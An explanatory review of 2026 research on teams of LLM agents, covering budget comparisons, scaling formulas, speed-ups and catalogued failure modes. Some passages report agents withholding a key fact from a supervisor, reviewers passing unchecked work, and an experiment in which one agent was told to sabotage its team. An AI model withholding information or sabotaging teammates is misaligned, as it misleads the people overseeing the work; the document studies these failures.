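*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from communication. Its teams consist of identical agents with no manager or assigned roles. Each agent claims a different approach, works in its own directory and posts results to a shared log. The prompt tells agents to adopt another agent's approach only when it is clearly better, and to keep at least one variation of their own. These instructions are meant to stop the whole team from following one idea too early.

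The researchers compared a team of k agents with the best of k independent agents, giving each agent the same budget. Their first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which an agent must discover the rules, controls and goal by playing. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solves less than 1% of the games when working alone. Newer models do far better, but a team can't improve on a single agent in a game that the agent always solves.

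To estimate the best of k agents, Park and colleagues ran 64 single agents on each game. If s of n agents succeed, the chance that a random group of k contains at least one success is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. On the game FT09, 6 of the 64 agents succeeded, so a group of three has a 25.9% chance. Teams of three that could communicate solved the game in 90% of their runs.

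| Number of agents | Games solved by the best independent agent | Games solved by the team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, so the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The clearest case is LP85, which none of the 64 single agents solved and teams of five solved in 65% of 20 runs. A single agent might still solve it occasionally, but 64 failures in a row would be unlikely if its true success rate were above about 4.6%. Even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would solve the game only about 21% of the time.

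The allowance limited the number of moves in the game, not the number of tokens. Teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. The extra tokens don't fully explain the gain, since independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three to match its results, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, though, the independent agents did better.

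Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times its usual number of moves on two games, LP85 and SB26. The agent never finished SB26, while teams of five with the same total number of moves solved it in 15% of runs. It also did much worse than the team on LP85. When five agents shared the number of moves normally given to one, the team did worse than the single agent. The researchers had picked both games because communication helped in them, so the size of the gain may not be typical.

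#### How one agent's progress helps another

A simple model from Park and colleagues explains how a team can beat separate attempts. Suppose a task has several stages, and agents can check when they have finished one. If X_ij is the time agent i needs for stage j, then

best independent time = min_i Σ_j X_ij

team time = Σ_j min_i X_ij

Suppose one agent needs 1, 5 and 2 hours for the three stages of a task, and another needs 4, 2 and 3. Working alone, the first takes 8 hours and the second takes 9. If both can use the first solution found for each stage, the team takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 hours.

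The advantage disappears when there is only one stage to check, because the two formulas are then the same. The model also assumes that sharing a solution takes no time and that the agents keep searching in different ways. If they all copy the same approach, five agents may achieve no more than one or two would.

Agents made this kind of progress on a packing task, where they had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle and could see a score for each version. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its own program was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the message and made it faster. A third then also counted contact with the walls of the rectangle. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best single agent and 0.894 for the best earlier result.

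One comparison is between the best of 20 three-agent teams and the best of 60 single agents. Each group had 180 agent-hours in total, but comparing the best runs doesn't show how an average team would do. In another task, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits, while the smallest program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares teams of ten with independent agents. On one task, the teams' average score was higher than the best score from 100 independent agents.

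The team's advantage disappeared on Terminal-Bench, where pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of the tasks and at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. Agents can run some tests of their own on this benchmark, but the official verifier runs only after they have finished. The independent pair also had two chances to pass, while the communicating pair submitted one joint result.

### Equal information

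Researchers can also give each arrangement the same information and let the amount of computation vary. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) did this in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, because an arrangement may do better just by reading more sources. They gave five kinds of team the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and basic prompt, and asked them to forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The agents could look up market prices but couldn't search the web.

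The Brier score used here is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
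| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | 15,113 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The market's own price a day earlier scored 0.152, slightly better than every team.

The study had no single-agent arrangement, so it doesn't show whether a team beats one. Its results do suggest that communication wasn't worth the extra tokens on this task, since the orchestrator's team used more than three times as many as the independent forecasters without scoring better. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting a true difference of 0.02 would take about 350 questions, and detecting the smaller gaps would take considerably more.

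Other comparisons have the same problem. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested two ways of sharing information between agents on customer-service tasks and found no detectable effect, but it had only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs.

### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies divided budgets differently. Tran and Kiela split one agent's budget among the team. Park and colleagues usually gave every team member a full budget and compared the team with an equal number of independent agents. When they split one agent's budget five ways, their team lost too, since each agent needs enough of the budget to discover something worth sharing.

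A larger budget can also do little for a single agent. Tran and Kiela's single agents improved very little beyond 1,000 or 2,000 thinking tokens, and Park and colleagues' single agents gained little from extra moves on the two games. Once a single agent has stopped improving, little performance is lost by spending the rest of the budget on other agents. But best-of-N benefits from this plateau too, so the plateau doesn't by itself explain why communication would help.

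The handoff argument also applies differently to the two sets of tasks. The agents in Tran and Kiela's tests had no tools, so a message could only pass on what a model had worked out from the question and its own knowledge. In Park and colleagues' games, an agent could learn what a button did by playing, then give the others information that wasn't in their contexts. The workers on Kim and colleagues' Finance Agent tasks could similarly return facts from different documents.

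Besides new information, agents need a way to tell which results to build on. In the packing task, they could see from the score whether a change had helped, but in a question about linked facts, a confident wrong answer can look as good as a right one. Terminal-Bench partly separates these two factors, because its agents could use tools and make discoveries but often couldn't check whether they were closer to a complete solution. The team didn't beat independent attempts there. A more direct test would be to hide the score in the packing task until the end and keep everything else the same.

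Even with a reliable score, a team may not beat independent agents. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) reports on agents that wrote programs to play games, with a measured score for each submission. Four independent agents and a team of four that reviewed one another's work had the same total limits of 32 submissions and one million output tokens. The best independent agent made 65.2% progress on average, the team 59.8% and a single run 47.8%. With only eight submissions per agent on average, the team had few chances to find an improvement and build on it. The reviews also used tokens from the same limit, which left fewer for the members' own attempts.

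## What happens as more agents are added?

Adding agents to a team can produce a better final result, or the same result sooner. Researchers can distinguish these effects by tracking each team's score over time. The extra agents only saved time if a smaller team eventually reaches the same score, but they improved the final result if the smaller team levels off below it. A test that stops every team after two hours can't distinguish the two, because the smaller team may still have been improving.

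### Speed and final scores in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares a single agent with small teams on two benchmarks. One is BrowseComp, a web-search test with 1,266 questions.

| Arrangement | Token limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Five peers, one of them the lead | 1 million each | 85.4% |
| Orchestrator that waits for its workers | None for the orchestrator | 88.5% |

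The team of five took 20% of the single agent's time. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts and fixed processing speeds, then added the measured time for tool use, so that a busy server couldn't distort the comparison. The team's lead of 1.1 points could easily be chance with this many questions, and its main benefit was speed. The orchestrator's lead of 4.2 points is less likely to be chance, but its unlimited budget may explain some of it.

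The five-agent team saved the most time on hard questions. Anthropic judged difficulty by how often earlier Claude models had answered correctly. Five agents were typically about three times as fast as one on questions that those models got right less than half the time, but no faster on questions that they always got right.

The second benchmark was ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its code. A team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent but used more tokens, and by the end of the runs both had levelled off at about the same score. Cohere's single agents finished behind its teams on this benchmark, but they had used far fewer tokens and might also have caught up with more.

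Anthropic later tested larger teams with Claude Opus 5.5. According to Understanding AI's account of that model's system card, most of the improvement came from increasing the team from one agent to ten. After two hours, a team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

A physics project gives some evidence that a large team can also reach a better final result. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had teams of up to 48 Opus 5.5 agents adjust two theoretical models of a material to enlarge the energy gap that protects a fragile quantum state of its electrons. The best teams enlarged the gap by factors of 10.8 in the first model and 16.3 in the second. Six agents working alone on the first model reached factors of 1.1 to 3.2. On the second model, three of six lone agents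 found no valid solution and the best reached 11.5.

Large gains required changing two kinds of term in the equations together. In an 18-agent team, different agents had found the useful terms of each kind. About 45% of that team's requests changed both kinds at once, compared with less than 1% of the isolated agents' requests. Each team member also used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. But there were only six isolated agents to choose from, so the best of 18 isolated agents would be a fairer comparison.

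### Ten teams of ten

A hundred agents can also work as several small teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, researchers ran ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. Each team was flat and had its own forum, and its members couldn't see the other teams' work.

The 12 tasks included speeding up programs for graphics processors, finding the source of groundwater pollution and writing formal mathematical proofs. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and worked for 12 hours on each task except one, which lasted six hours. A program scored their solutions. For each task, the researchers ran about 100 independent agents and about ten teams of ten.

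The expected best score from N runs was estimated by taking the best score in every possible group of N runs and averaging those scores. For example, if five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best is 5.4 for one run and 7.1 for two.

The advantage of teams over independent agents grew with the number of agents. With ten agents, one team beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. With 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 27%. Much of that gain came from one task, formalising a proof in mathematical analysis, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best independent agent 19.0. Without that task, the average gain was 3% with ten agents and 12% with 100.

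The researchers also tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. The average score of a single team fell as its size increased from 64 to 100 agents. However, there were only one or two runs at each of these sizes. The forum's index also showed the largest teams only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones, while small teams could see the whole list. This difference may have caused some of the decline.

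Teams larger or smaller than ten did best on some tasks. Two teams of 50 did best on Graph Node Classification, one of the four tasks. With budgets of 20 to 50 agents, teams of three to five did best on three of the 12 tasks.

The study held the number of agents and their working time equal, but not their token use. Members of Qwen teams used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents, depending on the task. At equal dollar cost, the Qwen teams scored higher on four of eight tasks than five agents using the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

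The gains were smaller with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen that left teams less room to improve. DeepSeek teams clearly outperformed independent agents at every budget on only two of eight tasks. On the proof task, where Qwen's teams had gained the most, independent DeepSeek agents scored about one point higher than teams.

#### Why several small teams can win

The researchers explain the results with a formula for the expected best of several runs. Suppose that the score of one run follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score is then μ + σZ, where Z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of N independent runs has an expected score of

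μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected largest of N values of Z.

To approximate a_N, one can look for the level u that, on average, one value in N exceeds. The chance of exceeding a high level u falls roughly in line with e^(−u²/2), so

N × e^(−u²/2) ≈ 1

u ≈ √(2 ln N)

A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams of size k. Replacing N with B/k gives the expected score of the best team:

V ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k))

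Here μ and σ describe the scores of teams of size k. The first term is the score of an average team, and the second is the benefit of choosing the best of several teams. For a hundred independent agents, the second term is large but μ is low. For a single team of 100, the second term is zero, since B/k = 1 and ln 1 = 0. Ten teams of ten have a smaller second term than the independent agents but a higher μ.

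The approximation is too high for the numbers of runs used here, so it is better to use exact values of a_N in calculations.

| Number of runs | Exact a_N | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 |

In a task called SwinMLP, agents had to speed up an image-processing network, and a score of 2 means that it runs twice as fast as before. Independent agents had a mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 1.50. Teams of ten had a mean of 6.74 and a standard deviation of 1.02. With a budget of 100 agents, the formula predicts

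best of 100 agents: 3.58 + 1.50 × 2.51 = 7.3

best of ten teams: 6.74 + 1.02 × 1.54 = 8.3

The predicted gain from using teams is 13%.

Going from 100 runs to ten lowers a_N by only 0.97. If the results of teams and single agents vary equally, teams do better at a budget of 100 agents whenever their mean is more than 0.97 standard deviations higher. At a budget of 1,000 agents, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations is enough, because a_N grows very slowly once there are many runs. This fits the finding that the advantage of teams grew with the budget.

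#### Where the formula goes wrong

On SwinMLP, the measured gain was 32.5%, far more than the predicted 13%. The formula almost exactly predicted the best team's score of 8.33, but the best of the 100 independent agents scored 6.29, below the predicted 7.3.

The best of 100 runs depends on the extreme upper end of the score distribution. A normal curve has no maximum, but scores on real tasks often do. In another graphics-processor task, the scores of single agents clustered just below 12. The formula predicted a gain of 0.8% from teams, but the researchers measured 39.8%.

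Failed runs cause a similar error by increasing the standard deviation. In a task about placing advertisements on a grid, some agents scored very badly, which gave a mean of 62.0 and a standard deviation of 17.9. The formula then predicts that the best of 100 agents will score 62.0 + 17.9 × 2.51 = 106.9, but the scale ends at 100 and the actual best score was 77.3.

On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula's prediction for the best of 100 agents was higher than any agent's actual score. It gave the wrong winner on three tasks, each time underestimating the teams. The measured gains are also uncertain because, with only ten or eleven teams per task, the expected best of ten is little more than the highest score any team happened to get.

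#### Teams with a manager

The researchers also replaced the forum with an orchestrator that managed nine workers. The workers couldn't communicate with one another and did nothing until they had an assignment. On the three tasks with usable results, these managed teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while flat teams averaged 76.5.

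The managed teams gained a manager and lost their forum, so either change could be responsible. The researchers blame both the time workers spent waiting and the need to share findings through the orchestrator. Testing a team with both a manager and a forum would help separate the effects of the two changes.

Leaders rarely emerged in flat teams. In 5 of 707 forum runs, one agent gave most of the instructions throughout. In one of these runs, five agents worked on the groundwater task. The leader divided up the search, settled a disagreement with a single test and gave each teammate a place in a queue of experiments. It also told one teammate to hold back, which left that agent mostly waiting for about 50 minutes. The team finished fourth out of ten.

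Central control has done better in other studies. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors spread least in teams whose orchestrator could check the workers' results, and the orchestrator scored highest in Anthropic's BrowseComp test. Agents searching for an obscure fact get no score while they work, so checking their findings can help. In the three tasks of the manager comparison, a program scored each submission during the run, so a manager's check adds much less, while the delays it causes do just as much harm.

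### How many agents add something new?

In 1913, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people working together, such as when pulling a rope, each contributed less as the group grew. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proposes a similar law for the independent evidence that agents add to a team.

They start from a formula that statisticians use for surveys in which people's answers are related. If the answers of N agents have a correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as

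N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0, thirty agents count as thirty. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 1.9, and even a million agents couldn't count as more than two.

The correlation may change with the size of the team. Bertalanič and Fortuna model it as ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

If β is 0, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and N_eff cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, but more slowly than the team does. If β is 1 or more, N_eff eventually grows in proportion to the size of the team.

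Most of their tests used small open models that answered a question independently and then revised their answers twice after reading those of their peers. On arithmetic word problems, debating agents had c = 0.57 and β close to 0, so N_eff couldn't exceed about 1.8. When the agents reread only their own answers, c was about 0.33 and β about 0.25. Thirty agents then counted as

30 / (1 + 0.33 × 29 × 30^(−0.25)) = 5.9

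These N_eff values measure how varied the answers are, not how useful they are. If thirty agents all give the correct answer, N_eff is 1. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the agents already agreed almost completely before they debated, so the debate had little variety to remove. On the arithmetic problems, wrong answers can be many different numbers, which raises N_eff without helping the team find the right one. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured the extent to which the agents were right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, N_eff on the arithmetic problems had a fixed upper limit even without debate.

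The theory also predicts that the number of peers an agent reads and the number of rounds affect agreement only through their product. Reading nine peers in one round should bring agents as close to agreement as reading three peers in each of three rounds. Having each agent read fewer peers would therefore not preserve variety if the agents also talked for proportionally more rounds.

The law's main practical use is to predict how large teams will perform from tests on small ones. Values of c and β estimated from teams of up to five agents predicted results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of no more than 12%. Mixing models from different developers lowered c and so raised the ceiling. Changing how the agents communicated didn't remove the ceiling.

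#### When extra agents lower accuracy

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of teams of one to eight agents. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation, and the first agent then wrote the answer. Teams using a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model generally did worse than one agent. With larger models, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as agents were added.

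A larger team produces a longer conversation, which could confuse the model. To test this, the researchers added neutral filler text so that every team had an equally long input. Accuracy still rose and fell as teams grew, so length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, run three times, so the fall from four agents to eight was only four answers out of 51. The models also date from 2024.

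Both studies concern question answering without a verifier. When a program can score each solution, a team needs only one good idea, and agents can ignore a popular but bad one. Agents that share a forum still tend to copy the top-scoring solution. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* reports that in one nine-agent run on the groundwater task, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new best solution within ten minutes. Splitting agents into separate teams limits the harm from copying, because a bad choice in one team can't spread to the others.

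### How much faster is a larger team?

Economists use an exponent λ, which they call the "stepping on toes" parameter, to describe how well a task can be shared. A team of n agents finishes the task n^λ times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents are therefore a hundred times as fast as one if λ = 1, and no faster if λ = 0.

According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. He notes that this is close to economists' estimates for human teams. Since n agents work for 1/n^λ of the time one agent would take, they use n^(1−λ) times as many agent-hours.

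| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Agent-hours at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 | Agent-hours at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 32 times | 126 times | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 allow a rough check of Ord's range with a different model. If n agents are s times as fast as one, then λ = ln s / ln n. On ProgramBench, three agents were 1.8 times as fast, so λ is 0.54. On the harder BrowseComp questions, five agents were typically about three times as fast, so λ is 0.68. Both values fall within Ord's range.

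Other results from the same tests fall outside it. On the easiest BrowseComp questions, the team was no faster than the single agent, so λ is 0. Over the whole benchmark, the team took a fifth of the single agent's time, which would make λ 1 and mean that the five agents lost nothing by working together. That estimate is probably too high, because the single agent could continue for up to 10 million tokens when it was stuck, while each team member had to stop after 1 million. Part of the time saved may therefore come from giving up sooner.

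The exponent λ also seems unlikely to stay the same as teams grow. In the parallel-teams study, teams of 100 had lower average scores than teams of 64 on all four tasks. If λ were 0.5 at every size, the teams of 100 would have worked 25% faster and should have been ahead after 12 hours. An estimate from small teams could therefore be far too high for a team of hundreds or thousands.

### OpenAI's 10,000-agent run

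In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had taken a few days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The team was 100 times as large as the largest one in the parallel-teams study.

OpenAI's Noam Brown mainly credits the unreleased model behind the run and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", according to Understanding AI. This is his opinion, not an experimental result. Understanding AI suggests he may have meant that a single agent would probably have found the solution eventually.

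If the run took three days, and Ord's range for λ applied to this model and a team of this size, a single agent would have needed between 300 days and about five years to reach a solution. So even if the model's capability was the main reason a solution was possible, the team could still have been the only practical way to get it that month.

It is much less clear that the team had to be so large. Brown said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and he said 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried a smaller team because running thousands of agents is so expensive. On the same assumptions, 1,000 agents would have taken 9 to 15 days and used a third to a half as many agent-hours. If several teams of 1,000 failed even with much more time than that, it would be good evidence that the other 9,000 agents did more than speed up the work.

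## Why do teams of capable models fail?

A team can do worse than one of its members, even when every member could have done the task alone. Its agents may accept work that nobody has checked properly, outvote the one agent that is right, fail to share the fact that would settle the question, or all try the same approach.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

Several later studies use the catalogue of failures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 transcripts from five scaffolds, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. They started without a list of types of failure and stopped when further transcripts revealed no new ones. Then, in each of three rounds, three annotators separately labelled the same five transcripts, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions.

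The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The three annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 transcripts from seven scaffolds. In a test, it matched human labels 94% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.77 because most failures are absent from most transcripts, which makes chance agreement high. It missed 23% of the failures that humans marked.

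| Group | Failures, with their share of all those labelled |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a step (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
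| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

In one case of withheld information, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username was a phone number, but it replied only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the logins kept failing.

Most of the 14 kinds of failure could also happen to an agent working alone. Even in the second group, the most common kind is an agent acting against its own reasoning. Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring other agents' input and withholding information together make up only about 10% of all failures. To find out how many failures teamwork causes, researchers would have to label single agents' transcripts in the same way.

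Labelling an error in a failed run also doesn't show that the error caused the failure, because successful runs contain the same kinds of error. ChatDev's agents checked their work incorrectly in 25% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones. MetaGPT's agents disobeyed the task's instructions more often in successful runs (33%) than in failed ones (17%).

#### Do newer agents fail in the same ways?

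Most of the original transcripts came from GPT-4o and other models of its time. Later studies find part of the same pattern. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the catalogue to agents that can consult a stronger model. Poor checking was still common on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Agents there also often ignored the stronger model's advice when the scaffold, rather than the agent, triggered the consultation. They ignored it much less often on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

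*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context. It reports that three of the original failures don't arise among these agents, including repeated steps, the most common failure in 2025. Other failures occur instead, such as an agent never discovering what another agent can do. How often each failure occurs therefore seems to depend heavily on the scaffold.

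Small differences between such studies mean little, because people find these labels hard to apply. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) uses its own categories, and initial agreement between its human annotators was low, with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4. Rerunning the original tasks with 2026 models would show more directly which failures have become rarer.

### Poor checking

Many teams include a reviewer that checks too little. ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but had errors when it ran. No agent had tested it against the rules of chess. A similar failure occurred with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. On one question in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting experiment, the later agents in a sequence gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence.

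Cemri and colleagues tried two remedies on ChatDev. They first rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it and reviewers had to look for unusual cases. They then changed the order of work so that the code went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent approved it or the team reached a limit. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% (8 programs) to 34.4% (11) with the new prompts and 40.6% (13) with the new order of work. On HumanEval, an easier coding test, it rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5% respectively. The extra rounds of revision also gave the agents more attempts, so better checking may not account for the whole gain.

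A second test suggests that checking doesn't always need another agent. It used 200 mathematics problems and a pair of agents, one of which could run code. With GPT-4, adding a section on verification to the prompt raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%. A redesigned team with a separate verifier reached 85.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the original. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84% to about 89%.

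### Outvoting the expert

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team can make use of its best member. Four agents each answered a question alone, discussed it for four rounds and then voted. In one task, they ranked 15 items by their survival value to a crew that has crash-landed on the Moon. The score is the total distance between the team's ranking and NASA's, so lower is better. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it NASA's reasoning about every item.

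| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Choosing a student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

A team of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion alone did little harm. Teams did worse than their expert when the other three agents knew less. Telling the agents which of them was the expert gave a clear improvement only in the election task. Pappu and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of people, in which groups usually matched their expert once they knew who it was.

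The transcripts show agents settling on positions between the expert's answer and their own. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew had landed on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more had significantly larger losses (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more to the expert had smaller ones.

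The loss also grew as teams went from two agents to four and eight, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. Part of this may come from the voting rule, because each team had one expert, whose share of the vote fell from a half to an eighth. Keeping the proportion of experts constant would show whether size itself increases the loss. These tests also used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

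#### Teams of stronger models

The researchers also formed teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave them 100 questions from each of five tests.

| Test | Best member | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
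| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper measures its headline loss of up to 41.1% against the last column, the score of a perfect judge who picks a correct answer whenever any member has one. The best member's score is a more realistic standard. Teams that weren't told who the expert was scored within two points of it on four tests. They fell far below it only on MATH-500, where the best member scored 73.5% and the other three scored between 33.5% and 59.5%.

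Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four tests. But the researchers chose the expert separately for each question, based on which members had answered it correctly, and a real team wouldn't have that information.

Two cases from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that newer models can also give up a correct view too easily. On one question, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority forecast. On another, agents looking for agreement settled near the midpoint of their estimates.

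#### Possible remedies

Having agents answer independently first doesn't prevent this problem, since every agent in these experiments did so before the discussion. Stronger instructions help more. The best prompt found by an automated search for the Moon task told agents that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. It reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone had an error of 13.6. A user who knows which agent is the expert would do better to ask only that agent.

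Letting agents stay silent when they had nothing to add raised their score on MATH-500 from 63% to 71% but lowered it on SimpleQA from 51% to 48%.

Compromise can also protect a team from a harmful member. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, the result hardly changed, although the researchers ran each version only three times. A team that always deferred to a named expert would lose this protection if the expert were wrong or malicious.

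### Facts that nobody shares

Sometimes each agent has only part of the evidence, so none is the expert. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the group has enough facts to choose correctly but each member's own facts point to the wrong choice.

Suppose four agents must hire either Ben or Ana, and every point in a candidate's favour counts equally. All four know three points for Ben and one for Ana. Each also knows a point for Ana that the others don't, such as an excellent reference. Every agent therefore sees Ben ahead by three points to two, but together they have five points for Ana and three for Ben.

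The agents don't know which of their facts are private, and shared facts have more chances to come up. If each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a fact that all four know comes up with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

A private fact comes up with probability 0.30. The agents also start out agreeing on Ben, so they may see no reason to keep looking. Human groups have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of many experiments, which found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

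*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 tasks in which the relevant facts were split among the agents. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The researchers also gave three of the tasks to people.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
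|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 groups | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. These rates don't measure how often teams fail in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks with misleading shared facts. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely without them.

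#### Anthropic's results with newer models

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates, investments or properties, and then voted for one. Each model took part in 400 trials. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option by majority about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so in 17% to 36% of trials. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

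Most of these groups did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Mythos 5's result shows that a model can largely overcome the problem. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Both could be right if only the newest models have learned to bring up their private facts and insist on them.

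#### Getting the facts into the discussion

Li and colleagues report that a simple structured communication protocol substantially improved results across model families. *Consilience* calls existing methods only partial solutions. The most reliable remedy in these experiments was to give one agent all the facts, which works as long as the facts fit into its context window.

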